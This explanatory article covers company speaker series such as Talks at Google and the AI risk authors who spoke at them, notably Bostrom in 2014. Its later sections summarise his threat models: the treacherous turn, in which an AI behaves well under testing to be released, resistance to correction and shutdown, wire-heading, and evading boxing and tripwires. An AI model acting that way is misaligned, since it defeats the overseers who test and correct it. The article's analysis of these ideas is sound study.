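# AI Risk Authors at Tech-Company Speaker Series: Talks at Google and Similar Events

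## Company speaker series and the records they leave

A company speaker series is a regular programme of talks by outside guests to a company's employees, which the company often records and publishes. The best documented is Talks at Google, formerly called Authors@Google and @Google Talks, which employees run as volunteers. Its speakers have included novelists, politicians, chefs and musicians, as well as several authors who argued that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe or even human extinction, a possibility known as AI risk. These authors made their case to employees of a company that was itself building AI. Google put most of the recordings online, so anyone can still check what the speakers said.

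### Why a company invites a touring author

Publishers were sending authors to offices before Google had a series. According to Adweek's summary of a San Francisco Chronicle report, Yelena Gitlin, a publicity manager at Bloomsbury, began taking authors to Microsoft and Starbucks in 2003 because people had become hard to lure into bookshops and readers were "often at work". In *Tour dates*, Scott Berkun listed talks at Sun Microsystems, Google, Yahoo, Macromedia and Adobe within three days in May 2005. In *Book tour schedule* (2007), another author wrote that most stops on a two-week tour were at company headquarters.

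Kim Ricketts, who had run readings for a university bookshop in Seattle, built a business arranging author talks at companies. In a 2006 Seattle Times article, still available from KSL as *Authors on the celebrity circuit*, she said that employees hear about something that interests them, the author meets an interested audience, and the publisher gets a room full of buyers. She told Publishers Weekly in 2007 that about 10% of the audience bought the book at an ordinary author event, compared with 50% to 80% at hers. These are her own estimates, and she was selling the service, but publishers kept sending her authors. Her readings rose from 15–20 a month in 2004 to about 30 in 2006. Google sometimes bought the books for its staff, often a hundred copies or more at a time.

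Booksellers were less pleased. Robert Sindelar of Third Place Books in Seattle told the same newspaper that some shops depended on five big author events a year and would close without them. The trade in author talks grew anyway. Penguin Random House counted Google and Facebook among the clients of its speakers bureau, and reported sales of more than 190,000 books at events for all the bureau's clients in 2017.

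Companies treat the talks as a benefit to staff. In a post from about 2017, Google called its series "one of the company's most beloved perks". In *Visiting Speakers on Microsoft campus*, a Microsoft employee named Greg also described the speakers who visited the Redmond campus as a perk. In a single week, they included a librarian, a historian and the Secretary of Homeland Security.

Google was willing to host authors of books that criticised it years before anyone spoke there about a book on AI risk. The journalist John Battelle (2005), in *Reading at Google*, described reading to nearly 200 employees from a book that covered privacy worries and allegations of arrogance at the company. He had wondered whether they would boo him, but they asked what might make Google fail and what they should do if they succeeded in everything they were building. He had no answer to the second question.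 Eric Schmidt, then the chief executive, chatted with him afterwards. This is Battelle's own account, written the next day in high spirits.

### How Talks at Google grew

Google's posts give different years for the start of the series. Erika Choung (2011), in *1000 @Google Talks videos now on YouTube*, dated it to the autumn of 2005, when employees noticed that "some amazing people" were passing through the hallways. She wrote that Malcolm Gladwell and James Surowiecki opened the formal programme. One of the founding volunteers also gave 2005, in an undated Google post about Hangouts, its video-calling product. According to the post of about 2017, the series began in 2006 and employees gave the first talks. Google's index page for the series also gives 2006.

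The earlier date has better support. Choung was writing only five or six years after the event, the founding volunteer was there, and the Chronicle independently reported that Google had hosted authors since autumn 2005. Battelle's reading took place that October. Ricky Opaterny's *Authors@Google* (April 2007) uses the phrase "for over the past year", which fits either date.

By that April, according to Opaterny, the series had spread from the headquarters in Mountain View, California, to seven American offices, London and Dublin, though Google's notice to librarians from the same week lists only six American offices. The volunteers had just opened a video archive on YouTube, and they uploaded the 1,000th video in March 2011. By about 2017 Google counted more than 4,000 events in total and about 12 talks a week, which agrees with the founding volunteer's figure of more than 50 a month. The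 2011 total is for videos and the 2017 total is for events, so the difference between them gives no reliable growth rate.

At twelve talks a week, Talks at Google would host about 600 a year, so any single talk on AI risk was a small part of the series. An invitation showed that someone at Google wanted to hear the author and was willing to host the talk, but not that management agreed with the author's views. On the page for the series' podcast, Google attributes guests' opinions solely to the guests. The podcast was still releasing author talks in April 2025.

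The talks also reached people outside the room. In the first year they took place only in Mountain View, and the volunteers soon rented video equipment to reach other offices. When Salman Rushdie read in New York in June 2008, about 200 people filled the auditorium and employees in three more offices watched by video link, according to *Rushdie @ Google* (2008), an account by a visiting English professor. For Noam Chomsky's talk in Boston that year, the volunteers borrowed equipment from New York and unplugged the café's refrigerators to cut the noise. In 2011, people in more than 25 offices watched the novelist George R. R. Martin give the first talk that the volunteers streamed live to the public. The refrigerator story comes from a post promoting Hangouts, so it may exaggerate the old equipment's faults.

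Larger audiences left less time for each person's question. In Google (2008), an engineer wrote that at the company's technical talks "there was never enough time for all the questions", and that nobody could be sure the best ones were getting asked. The engineer's remedy was a program, known inside the company as Dory, that let employees submit questions and vote on which ones the speaker or moderator should take. Google later used it for talks by political candidates and authors too.

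### TechTalks, Microsoft Research and other series

Google ran a second series, Google TechTalks, alongside Authors@Google. Mike Franks (2006) copied the company's descriptions of both in *Google Speaker Series on video*. Authors@Google brought authors in to read from their work. TechTalks had a broader stated scope that included law, medicine and the arts, but in practice its talks tended to be technical. RRID's *Google Tech Talks* (2022), an entry in a registry of research resources, describes a "grass-roots program" for the technical community, with talks that ranged from broad overviews to deep dives and from well-established subjects to "wildly speculative" ones. A TechTalks speaker could expect listeners who had come for the technical detail, while an author on a book tour might face engineers, salespeople and lawyers together.

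In *Videos of talks*, Kevin McCurley (2007) explained why Google recorded so many talks. Employees with a scheduling conflict could watch later, staff at other sites could keep up, and speakers who agreed to a public release reached far more people.

Microsoft's programmes were more scattered. The company announced the December session of a monthly speaker series in Silicon Valley, with its head of research as the guest (Microsoft, 2001). Microsoft Research in Cambridge, England, ran public talks, from which 843 entries survive, the latest from November 2022. Nearly all are on technical subjects such as optical microscopy and programming languages.

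Microsoft's video library also includes other talks by authors on tour. In *Future Ethics*, Cennydd Bowles spoke about the moral problems facing technologists. Jaron Lanier, then on Microsoft's staff, argued in *Who Owns the Future?* that digital networks had "decimated the middle class". The invitation to a Microsoft Research lunch, *MSPAC with Dr. Francis Slakey* (2012), gives the usual order of remarks, questions, and then a signing of books on sale in the room. For some talks, Microsoft published more than a video. Digital Workplace Group's *Paul Miller’s keynote speech to Microsoft about the digital future of work* (2012) announced both a recording and a transcript.

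Google's archive is the largest and easiest to search, and most of the surviving evidence about AI risk authors comes from it. Yahoo, Adobe and Sun left much sparser records, mostly dates on authors' tour schedules.

### The AI risk argument

The authors who spoke about AI risk at these companies disagreed on many points, but most of them started from the same argument. Much of its vocabulary comes from *Superintelligence* (2014), a book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom.

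1. Engineers often build a system around an *objective function*, a rule that gives each outcome a score, which the system tries to make high. Suppose the score is the output of one factory.
2. Machines may one day pass human ability by a wide margin. A *superintelligence* is an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in nearly every field.
3. The last stretch could go fast. Designing AI takes intelligence, so a system that is good at it could help to build a better one, which could help to build a better one still. An *intelligence explosion* is a rapid rise in machine ability that comes about in this way.
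4. Ability does not bring good aims with it. According to the *orthogonality* thesis, how capable a system is does not settle what it aims at. A superintelligence could go on pursuing factory output and nothing else.
5. Some subgoals help with almost any aim, a thesis known as *instrumental convergence*. A factory system that someone has switched off produces nothing, and one with more steel and electricity produces more. It therefore has reason to stay in operation and to gain resources, without any malice or fear of death.
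6. The score leaves out most of what people value. If only output counts, and draining a river would raise output by one unit, then the highest-scoring plan drains the river. *Alignment* means making an AI system's goals and behaviour match what people intend. Bostrom's *control problem* is the problem of ensuring that a superintelligence does what its makers intend.
7. A superintelligence with the wrong objective would have reason to resist correction and would be better at resisting than people are at correcting. If nobody has solved the control problem by then, the outcome could be catastrophe or extinction.

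A listener can reject the argument at several points. The orthogonality thesis is about which aims are possible, not which ones real training methods are likely to produce, so someone who expects engineers to catch bad aims in testing can accept it without alarm. Instrumental convergence applies most to systems that make long plans in pursuit of a goal, and very little to a program that sorts photographs. The pace of progress matters because it determines how much time people have to find and fix mistakes. They might manage this over decades, much as engineers did with aircraft, but if machine ability climbs within months, the first serious failure may leave nobody able to repair it. The argument doesn't require an intelligence explosion, though, since slow progress could also end with systems that people depend on and can no longer switch off.

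Many software engineers work with objective functions every day, so a speaker at a technology company could skip the explanation a general audience needs, or apply the point to the listeners' own products.

### Comparing one talk with another

Tailoring is a change in content, examples, order or tone that a speaker makes for a particular audience. A single talk is poor evidence of it, as the account of Rushdie's reading shows. The professor in the audience thought that Rushdie had tailored his remarks "quite nicely", citing his praise for search engines and online archives, which he had used to research his novel. But Rushdie may have mentioned those archives at every bookshop on the tour. It is more reliable evidence that he addressed his listeners as "people interested in the future", and that he raised his reservations about Google's scanning of books still in copyright when one of them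 asked what the company could do to make his job easier.

The remedy is to compare the company talk with a lecture the author gave on the same book or argument to an audience outside any company. Book tours often include such lectures. The writer Michael Nielsen was scheduled to speak at Authors@Google and the San Francisco Public Library on the same day, and at Microsoft and Town Hall Seattle the next day. For Bostrom's 2014 visit to Google, the comparison is his lecture at the University of California, Berkeley, that September. MIRI (2014), the research institute that hosted the lecture, pointed readers to a video and a transcript.

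The two talks should fall within a few months of each other, because authors revise their arguments and AI changes. Even then, a shorter slot or a host who preferred an interview to a lecture can explain a difference. Berkun's schedule lists "Schedules and other lies" for both Sun and Yahoo but "Lessons from the browser wars" for Google, and it doesn't show whether he chose the different talk or his hosts asked for it. A passage about the company's own work is much stronger evidence of tailoring than a missing example.

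What survives of a talk also depends on the form of the record. A transcript loses the tone and timing that a video keeps, and an editor may have tidied a published text or cut the questions. A second-hand account includes whatever struck the witness. The professor at Rushdie's reading, for example, recorded a single question and a bright red exercise ball on the auditorium floor.

A complete video shows what the author said, in what order, and which questions people asked aloud, but not who was watching, in the room or at the linked offices, or what they thought. It also doesn't show why a question went unasked. Perhaps nobody had it, time ran out, or colleagues voted for a different one. Some people may have kept quiet because of the camera. In 2012 Microsoft Research told anyone who did not want their voice or image recorded to "consider this before attending". The public archive is also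 a selection, so an author may have given a talk that has no video online. Google's index page describes all the talks as available on YouTube, but in 2007 McCurley wrote that speakers could choose whether to release theirs. Some events were also closed to the public, such as the one that the journalist Antonia Juhasz listed in *Video of Authors@ Google* (2008).

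## What Google employees had heard about machine intelligence before Bostrom came

By the time Nick Bostrom spoke at Google in September 2014, visitors had been talking to its staff about human-level AI for at least eight years, and most of them treated it as worth building. The clearest warnings came at an academic conference that Google hosted and at a private meeting of about twenty engineers, not in an author talk. The evidence is mainly titles, published descriptions and participants' recollections, which are more reliable for each speaker's subject than for their exact words.

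### Talks on human-level AI, 2006 to 2011

Douglas Lenat (2007) gave a Google TechTalk on 30 May 2006, and the video went online the following year. His company, Cycorp, had been working since 1984 on Cyc, a large store of knowledge about the world and a program that reasons from it. Lenat opens the abstract by asking where HAL is, now that 2001 is long past. HAL is the spaceship computer in the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*, which chats with the crew and then kills all but one of them. Lenat was complaining that computers still could not converse like HAL, not worrying that they might kill people. He then turns to the "high hopes" people had held for decades that computers would amplify their mental abilities.

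Larry Page, one of Google's founders, also had high hopes for AI. In 2006 he said that the ultimate search engine "would understand everything in the world", and that some people could call that artificial intelligence. *Google and AI* (Modha, 2007) reported that he told a science conference in February 2007 that AI was closer than people thought. Page reasoned that human DNA compresses to about 600 megabytes, so the brain's algorithms are probably not very complicated, and a lot of computation should eventually approximate them.

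The AI researcher Ben Goertzel gave a TechTalk on 30 May 2007, exactly a year after Lenat's. He lists the talk among his recordings as "Artificial General Intelligence: Now Is the Time". Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that can handle the whole range of problems that people can, unlike a program built for one task. Goertzel wrote about the visit that week in *Is Google Secretly Creating an AGI?* (2007).

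Peter Norvig, Google's director of research, introduced the talk with a joke, which Goertzel paraphrased from memory. In it, Page asked whether Google should be doing something about thinking machines. Norvig went to add "Human-level intelligence" to the company's planning software, but first had to modify the program because its calendar didn't go far enough into the future. He scheduled the item for 2030. Within an hour, someone had added a Macintosh version, due 90 days later.

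Goertzel suspected that a date 23 years away meant "Somebody else's problem!" Norvig also said he saw himself as building useful tools that would speed up the work of future AGI researchers. Goertzel came away convinced that Google was making no serious effort at AGI. Its culture prized coding and data, while he thought the problem was mainly conceptual. He predicted that if Google ever got an AGI, "they will buy it rather than build it".

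Goertzel doesn't mention giving any warning in the talk when he describes it in his post. He brings up Google's slogan "Don't Be Evil" as a possible philosophy of Friendly AI, the researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's name for AI that stays well disposed towards people, but drops the subject in the same sentence. This is weak evidence that he tailored the talk to his audience, because he was ill and overtired that day, rushed through some of his points and never gave his usual conclusion. He spoke about the ethics of AGI at a specialist workshop in Memphis in March 2008 and at a conference on the future of AI in October 2009, but those talks were on a different subject from the one at Google.

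Goertzel was not persuaded by Bostrom's case for alarm either. In *Superintelligence*, a review with the same title as Bostrom's book, Goertzel (2015) granted that the arguments had "some logical foundation". But he objected that people often discussed them as if they proved a terrible outcome was likely, when they proved only that it was possible. He also thought the dangers were specific to AI that maximises a reward.

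Goertzel wrote that some of the younger staff at the 2007 talk were "pretty interested", and a few conversations followed. Less than three weeks later, McCurley announced a Google Research website where anyone could search for and watch videos of talks, so those who had missed this one could catch up.

In August 2011 Google hosted AGI-11, the fourth in a series of academic conferences on artificial general intelligence (AGI), in Mountain View. Its organisers invited researchers who were trying to build intelligence "at the human level and beyond". One workshop took place at Google's headquarters on 4 August. According to IIIM's *Summary of Workshop on Self-Programming, 2011 (AGI-11, Google, CA.)*, seven authors presented work on systems that program themselves, and the participants discussed whether such systems could help to produce AGI. That question is close to the idea behind an intelligence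 explosion.

AGI-11 also addressed the danger in a session on the "Ethics of Advanced AGI", and its proceedings include a paper by Daniel Dewey (2011), *Learning what to value*. The abstract, which Tim Tyler (2011) copied to an online discussion group that April, begins with the mathematician I. J. Good's theory of an intelligence explosion. Dewey was concerned with how well human values would fare afterwards. Bostrom brought recognisably the same problem to Google three years later, but Dewey was writing for specialists at a conference. The accounts of the event do not include the number of Google employees who attended.

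### Ray Kurzweil's talk and his job at Google

The inventor and writer Ray Kurzweil gave a 79-minute talk in Google's author series on *How to Create a Mind*, his book about how the brain works and how to build a machine like it. The talk's published description presents understanding the brain and using that knowledge to build more intelligent machines as "the most important project in human-machine civilization". It also includes praise from the president of MIT, who writes that a non-biological intelligence that will "soar past our own" is within reach. The computer scientist Raj Reddy, who also praises the book, calls superhuman intelligence necessary for solving humanity's grand challenges.

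The description contains no warning. But its purpose was to sell the book, and Kurzweil may have said more about the risks during the talk.

The video of Kurzweil's talk was online by 12 December 2012, when Danaylov (2012), in *Authors at Google*, recommended it to readers of a blog about the future. Three days later, The Next Web's *Renowned futurist Ray Kurzweil joins Google to work on machine learning* (2012) reported his hiring. He started on 17 December as a director of engineering, working on machine learning and language processing. Some of the people who had heard him as a visiting author were now his colleagues. He was still at Google in September 2014, when he asked Bostrom a question.

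Kurzweil had written about the dangers of AI for years and had concluded that the work should continue. He explained why in a 2017 Council on Foreign Relations conversation, transcribed as *The Future of Artificial Intelligence and its Impact on Society*. He said people who think about powerful technologies should first feel delight at the prospect of ending poverty and disease, then alarm at the destruction the technologies could cause, including "existential risks". Finally, they should recognize a "moral imperative" to keep going while attending to the danger. He opposed banning or slowing AI and proposed as a model the guidelines that biologists had drawn up about forty years earlier at Asilomar in California, which he credited with helping to keep biotechnology safe.

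The 2017 conversation was with a foreign-policy audience, more than four years after the book talk, so it doesn't show what he told Google in 2012. It does show that a prominent member of Google's staff could take the danger seriously and still want to go faster.

Kurzweil also said there that since 1999 he had been predicting human-level AI for 2029. By his account, the consensus among experts at a 2006 conference was that it would take about fifty years. His forecast, which had earned him a reputation as an optimist, was only a year earlier than the 2030 date in Norvig's joke, which was too remote for the planning software to display.

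Kurzweil's hiring means that Google's leaders were comfortable giving a senior post to someone with these views, but it is weak evidence of what other employees believed. He later referred to Page as his first boss.

### DeepMind and the ethics board

In January 2014 Google bought DeepMind, a London company that was trying to build general-purpose learning systems, reportedly for $400 million or more. Goertzel had been half right, because DeepMind had no AGI to sell but its team openly wanted to make one.

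The technology news site The Information reported at the time that DeepMind had pressed for an ethics board as part of the deal, and that the board would set rules for how Google could use the technology. Google did not publish the names of the board's members. Employees who followed the news could have learned that some of their new colleagues thought AI needed special oversight. However, rules on how a company uses AI are separate from the control problem, which is about restraining the system itself.

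### Douglas Hofstadter's meeting with Google researchers

In May 2014, about twenty engineers from Google's AI teams met Douglas Hofstadter. His *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), a book on minds, machines and self-reference, had drawn many people into AI. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, who had recently left Microsoft to help lead Google's machine intelligence work, organised the meeting.

The account comes from one participant, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, who had been Hofstadter's doctoral student. Mitchell (2019) tells the story in "Terrified", the prologue to *Artificial Intelligence*. She took most of her quotations from an interview with Hofstadter after the meeting, and says they accurately capture the content and tone of what he told the group. They are therefore good evidence of his argument, but not a transcript.

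The engineers introduced themselves first, and several said that reading *Gödel, Escher, Bach* when they were young had led them into AI. Hofstadter then told them he was terrified.

He explained that when he began working on AI in the 1970s, human-level machines had seemed so far away that he felt no danger. His opponents then were philosophers who said such machines were impossible. He thought they were possible in principle, but not in his lifetime or his children's.

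Hofstadter's first doubts came from chess. In his book he had predicted that no program built only for chess would ever beat every human player, because playing that well would take general intelligence. Strong players recognise patterns on the board instead of searching through vast numbers of moves, and he had been persuaded that a machine would need to do the same. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue, a specialised machine that relied on searching, beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. Hofstadter admitted to the engineers that he had been "dead wrong".

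Computer-written music upset Hofstadter far more. He would have staked his life on the belief that a program would need something like human emotions before it could write beautiful music. Then he came across EMI, a program by the composer David Cope that wrote pieces in the style of famous composers. He played one of its Chopin imitations on his own piano and was deeply troubled.

Hofstadter later tried EMI on an audience at the Eastman School of Music that included teachers of music theory and composition. A pianist played a little-known Chopin mazurka and one by EMI, and many of the teachers took EMI's for the real one. One listener thought the genuine Chopin piece had "grace and charm" but lacked Chopin's powers of invention. Hofstadter told the Google group that EMI threatened to destroy what he most cherished about humanity, and nobody in the room spoke.

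He then said that Google's own work on translation, speech and computer-generated art worried him, as did its embrace of Kurzweil and the Singularity, the moment when self-improving AI passes human intelligence. He strongly doubted that Kurzweil was right, but feared that people would notice nothing unusual until machines had overtaken them. "We will be relics," he said, and he did not want his children to be "left in the dust". He ended by telling the engineers he was horrified that people were "rushing ahead blindly and deliriously" to create such machines.

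Hofstadter's fear that machines would suddenly overtake humans overlaps with the AI risk argument, but Mitchell traces his terror to the possibility that intelligence, creativity and perhaps consciousness would turn out to be easy to produce, a mere "bag of tricks". A machine that composed like Chopin and obeyed every instruction would still have appalled him. Bostrom worries instead about a superintelligence with the wrong goal, which would be just as dangerous whatever its existence implied about the depth of the human mind.

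Mitchell writes that the audience "appeared mystified, embarrassed even". She thought nothing Hofstadter had described was frightening or new to these researchers. Several predicted that human-level AI would probably arrive within thirty years, largely because of Google's advances in deep learning, which trains networks with many layers of simple units on large amounts of data. Mitchell, who was sceptical of alarm about superintelligence, had expected human-level AI to take more than a century, and their confidence startled her.

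She could not tell from their faces why they reacted as they did. Some may have dismissed the fear. Others may have been embarrassed, having just credited Hofstadter's book with their choice of career and then heard him call the results terrible. The researchers' prediction is firmer evidence because they said it aloud. But it came from several people in a group of about twenty, and it was only about timing. Someone can expect human-level AI soon without having decided whether it will be safe.

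### Bostrom's audience in September 2014

Bostrom had probably spoken at a Google event before his talk in California. The Future of Humanity Institute (2015), his research centre at Oxford, lists "Google@Thought, Brussels" for March 2014. The entry doesn't name the speaker or subject, but it appears next to one for a talk called "Superintelligence". The Brussels event probably didn't reach many of the people who came to hear Bostrom in California.

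Employees who had followed the subject at Google would have known that some researchers were aiming for human-level AI, and would have seen forecasts that put it between about 2030 and the mid-2040s. They might also have heard that machines could one day improve themselves. They were much less likely to have encountered the arguments about orthogonality and instrumental convergence. Apart from the session and Dewey's paper at AGI-11, no title or description points to these questions. Many listeners would have joined the company after Goertzel's visit, and some sales or legal staff may have known only what they had read in newspapers.

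Almost all the attitudes on record are those of Google's leaders and AI specialists. They were confident about progress, and Norvig was amused by talk of thinking machines. By late 2015 he had noticed a change in the public mood, remarking to Goertzel that people had gone quite suddenly from outrage that AI research was failing to outrage that it might succeed.

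## Nick Bostrom at Google in 2014

Nick Bostrom was due to speak at Google's headquarters in Mountain View at 1 pm on Thursday 11 September 2014, near the end of an American tour for his book *Superintelligence*. Google published the video of the talk on 22 September and credited Boris Debic as the host. The questions start 45 minutes and 14 seconds into the recording. Ray Kurzweil, who had joined Google less than two years earlier, asked the first question.

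The date of the visit comes from a tour schedule posted in advance by the Future of Humanity Institute (2014), Bostrom's centre at Oxford. Google's description of the video survives in a blog post, Integral Options' *Nick Bostrom* (2014), where it was copied two days after publication. The video is the full record of what Bostrom said. The closest written guides are the book, which the lecture condensed, and slides and transcripts from other occasions when he made the same argument. The written sources on the questions give only the starting time and Kurzweil's name, not what he asked or how Bostrom answered.

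### The tour

Three of the seven American stops were workplaces: Microsoft Research, Google and Noblis, a technology contractor in Washington. Those talks were to start between noon and 1:30 pm, when staff could come over lunch, and the four public talks were scheduled for the late afternoon or evening. On 9 September, Bostrom was to speak at Microsoft Research at 1:30 pm and at a sold-out event at Town Hall Seattle at 6 pm. Comparing these two talks would be the best way to test whether he tailored his material, because they shared a city and a day and differed only in audience.

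The public lecture closest to Bostrom's Google talk was at the University of California, Berkeley, the following evening. He gave another on 13 October at the Oxford Martin School, a research school at his own university. Neither audience was neutral. The Berkeley host, MIRI, called him a frequent collaborator with its researchers in *Nick Bostrom to speak about Superintelligence at UC Berkeley* (2014), so many people there had probably met the argument before. Two of the three hosts that the Oxford Martin School listed for its event were research groups that Bostrom directed. MIRI directed its readers to a recording of the Berkeley lecture by BookTV, the book programming of the American channel C-SPAN.

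The publicity for Bostrom's Google talk seems to have been no milder than the publicity for his other talks. In its blurb, Google asked whether artificial agents will "save or destroy us" and warned that a superintelligence could become extremely powerful, "possibly beyond our control". It then compared people's future position with that of gorillas, whose fate now depends more on humans than on the gorillas themselves. Future of Life Institute's *Nick Bostrom* (2014) shows that the organisers of the Harvard talk a week earlier had used the same question, and C2ST, the Chicago Council on Science and Technology, printed the gorilla passage in the same words. The Oxford text is slightly milder, with "very powerful" and nothing about losing control. The wording probably came from the publisher, so it is evidence of what Google was willing to publish, not of what Bostrom chose to tell its staff.

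### From economic growth to expert forecasts

Bostrom opens *Superintelligence* with the growth of the world economy. A few hundred thousand years ago, he writes, humanity needed about a million years to add enough productive capacity to sustain another million people at subsistence level. By 5000 BC, after the spread of farming, this took two centuries, and in the modern economy it takes ninety minutes.

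He then uses economist Robin Hanson's estimates of how long the world economy took to double: 224,000 years among hunter-gatherers, 909 years in farming societies and 6.3 years in industrial ones. Farming sped up growth about 246 times, and industry about 144 times. A third jump of similar size would cut the doubling time to between nine and sixteen days. Bostrom puts it at about two weeks, and remarks that people in earlier periods would have found today's growth just as preposterous.

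Bostrom says the rest of his case doesn't depend on this curve, and he places little weight on the pattern. Two jumps are weak evidence for a third, and the figures don't show what would cause one. His stronger reasons come from what machines could be like.

The book covers several routes to superintelligence: AI that programmers write, whole brain emulation (scanning a brain finely enough to run it as software), genetic enhancement of human intelligence, implants that link brains to computers, and better networks between people. In *Letter from Utopia*, an interview from some years later, Bostrom told Fitch that he gave emulation some probability but thought "synthetic means" more likely to get there first. On that view, the most likely route was work much like that of Google's own AI teams.

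Machines would also have advantages over any person. In *Taking superintelligence seriously*, a review of the book, Brundage (2015) highlights how easily people can copy software, edit it and give it more memory and processing power. Bostrom also thinks most people misjudge the scale of intelligence. CSER, a Cambridge research centre on existential risk, quotes him on the usual view of it, with the village idiot at one end and Albert Einstein or the physicist Ed Witten at the other. His own scale starts far lower, with a mouse well above the bottom and the idiot and Witten almost side by side. He compares AI progress to a train that doesn't stop at "Humanville Station", since an AI could take decades to reach the idiot's level and then pass Witten's soon afterwards.

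Forecasts of when human-level machine intelligence will arrive have a poor record, as Bostrom admits. Since the 1940s, people have kept predicting that it was about twenty years away. He thinks twenty years suits forecasters because it is near enough to attract attention, leaves time for breakthroughs nobody can yet imagine, and may be about as long as the forecaster's remaining career. Peter Norvig chose a similar interval at Google in 2007, when he joked about scheduling human-level intelligence for 2030, 23 years later.

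Bostrom relied on surveys. *The Road Ahead*, his slides for a conference of AI researchers, showed the years by which four groups estimated a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of human-level machine intelligence. The survey defined this as a machine that can do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person.

| Group | 10% chance | 50% chance | 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 2023 | 2048 | 2080 |
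| Conferences on artificial general intelligence | 2022 | 2040 | 2065 |
| Greek association for AI | 2020 | 2050 | 2093 |
| Most cited AI authors | 2024 | 2050 | 2070 |
| All four combined | 2022 | 2040 | 2075 |

People who attend a conference on artificial general intelligence are likely to be optimistic about it, but their even-odds date was only ten years earlier than that of the most cited authors. The spread within each group was much wider. For the four groups combined, the one-in-ten date and the nine-in-ten date were 53 years apart. Kurzweil's forecast of 2029 was earlier than every group's even-odds date but later than every group's one-in-ten date.

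In October 2011, while writing the book, Bostrom told the Oxford Transhumanists that he was working more on what would happen if machines equaled people than on whether or when they would.

### How fast machines might pass people

*Takeoff* is Bostrom's word for the rise from human-level ability to strong superintelligence. In his slides, he distinguishes the time until a takeoff begins from the time it lasts. People could wait a century for human-level AI and then have only a week to deal with the takeoff. He calls a takeoff fast if it lasts minutes, hours or days, intermediate if it lasts months or years, and slow if it lasts decades or centuries.

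The book expresses the speed as a fraction:

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the skilled design effort that goes into improving the system. Recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. While human engineers do nearly all the work, the effort stays roughly constant and the system's ability rises steadily. Bostrom uses "the crossover" for the point at which the system starts to contribute more of the effort than its makers do.

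If the system's contribution is proportional to its intelligence, *I*, and recalcitrance stays the same, intelligence grows exponentially, at a rate of *cI*, where *c* is a constant. A system that improves itself by 10% a month would double its intelligence in a little over seven months and triple it in about a year. But if recalcitrance also rises in proportion to *I*, the two cancel out and intelligence grows at a steady rate. An engineer who has watched a product get harder to improve with every release could therefore accept Bostrom's formula and still expect a slow takeoff.

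The speed of takeoff matters partly because it affects whether the first project to reach superintelligence can stay ahead of its rivals. Philosophical Disquisitions (2014), a blog that worked through the book that July, sets out three theses behind Bostrom's argument that catastrophe is the default outcome. They are orthogonality, instrumental convergence, and the claim that the first superintelligence could gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to let it dominate the world. If takeoff lasts a few days, a rival project that is six months behind never catches up, but several projects would probably stay close together if it lasts thirty years.

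In his slides, Bostrom allows for either a singleton (a single power at the top) or a multipolar outcome (several powers), and says things could "easily go wrong" in both.

### Controlling a superintelligence

In the book, Bostrom argues that testing, the obvious safeguard for a software company, could fail because of what he calls the treacherous turn. A system with aims its makers would reject has reason to behave well while it is weak, because good behaviour gets it released. Its makers would then learn little from test results about what it would do once nobody could switch it off.

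The system's aims could go wrong even if nobody intended harm. Bostrom uses the term *perverse instantiation* for cases where a system satisfies the wording of its goal in a way its makers never meant. A system told to produce smiles might fill the galaxies with trillions of tiny smiley faces. His slides also list less obvious failures, such as wire-heading, in which a system seizes control of its own reward signal, and mind crime, in which a system runs and mistreats simulations detailed enough to be conscious.

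Bostrom accepts that a superintelligence would know what its makers had meant. He told Fitch that the word "empathy" covers both understanding other people's feelings and caring about them. Psychopaths are often good at understanding what others think and feel without being moved by their pain, and they use that understanding to manipulate people. An AI would care only if its designers had succeeded in making it care.

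Bostrom divides his remedies into capability control and motivation selection. Capability control limits what the system can do. Engineers might isolate it from the outside world, withhold information from it, or set tripwires that shut it down if it behaves suspiciously. Motivation selection shapes the system's goals, for example by keeping them modest and including the goal of affecting the world as little as possible.

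Bostrom has little faith in capability control. *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, an outline of the argument from a university seminar in Karlsruhe, attributes this to his view that a superintelligence is likely to see ways of acting on the world that people do not. The outline presents motivation selection as the only method with any chance of working. Bostrom told Fitch, less starkly, that boxes and secrecy were extra precautions that nobody should rely on.

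Motivation selection is difficult because somebody has to decide which values to put in. Bostrom thinks it impossible to list everything people care about, define each item exactly and settle every trade-off on the first attempt. He proposes *indirect normativity*, in which programmers would specify a procedure for finding the goal and the system would carry it out. For example, they might ask the system to do whatever people would have wanted if they had known more, been smarter and had 40,000 years to think about it. The system would then do much of the intellectual work, because it would be better at it than the programmers.

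But programmers would still have to specify whose wishes count and what "smarter" means. They would also have to give the system the goal of following the procedure, which is most of the original problem.

In his TED talk *What happens when our computers get smarter than we are?* (2015), six months after the Google visit, Bostrom said he was fairly optimistic that people could solve the control problem. He wanted them to solve it before anyone built a superintelligence.

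### The same lecture in Oxford and Berkeley

In November 2014, a listener who had gone through the Google, Oxford and Berkeley recordings found the presentations roughly the same and thought that people who had read the book would learn nothing new from them. This is one person's judgement, but it fits the way Bostrom reused material elsewhere. He used Humanville Station in both the book and his TED talk. He also repeated the point of the book's gorilla comparison, telling the TED audience that fairly minor changes in the brain had taken the species from broken-off branches to intercontinental missiles. He was still using the gorilla comparison more than a year after the tour, when The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday* (2015) profiled him.

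Bostrom's talk at Google was a little shorter than those in Oxford and at Berkeley, with questions starting about six and eight minutes earlier in the recording, respectively. The hosts' introductions may account for some of the difference, and a lunchtime slot could account for the rest. Bostrom may also have finished sooner because he skipped basic explanations for an audience of engineers, so it isn't possible to tell from the timings alone whether he changed the content.

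*The Road Ahead*, by contrast, has slides that clearly suit a specialist audience. Bostrom covered the book's main theses in one slide and devoted most of the rest to what the field should do. He wanted AI developers and safety researchers to collaborate and trust each other more, and serious projects to be aware enough of the risk to hire safety experts. He listed lines of research, including specific technical problems, and included companies such as Google's DeepMind among the places where the work could happen.

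He also proposed a "Common Good Principle" that people should develop superintelligence only for the benefit of all humanity and in line with widely shared ethical ideals. He added that this was consistent with commercial rewards along the way, a qualification of obvious interest to a company audience. If Bostrom had told Google's staff the same thing, it would have been strong evidence that he tailored his talk to them, but the listener who compared the three talks mentioned no such departure.

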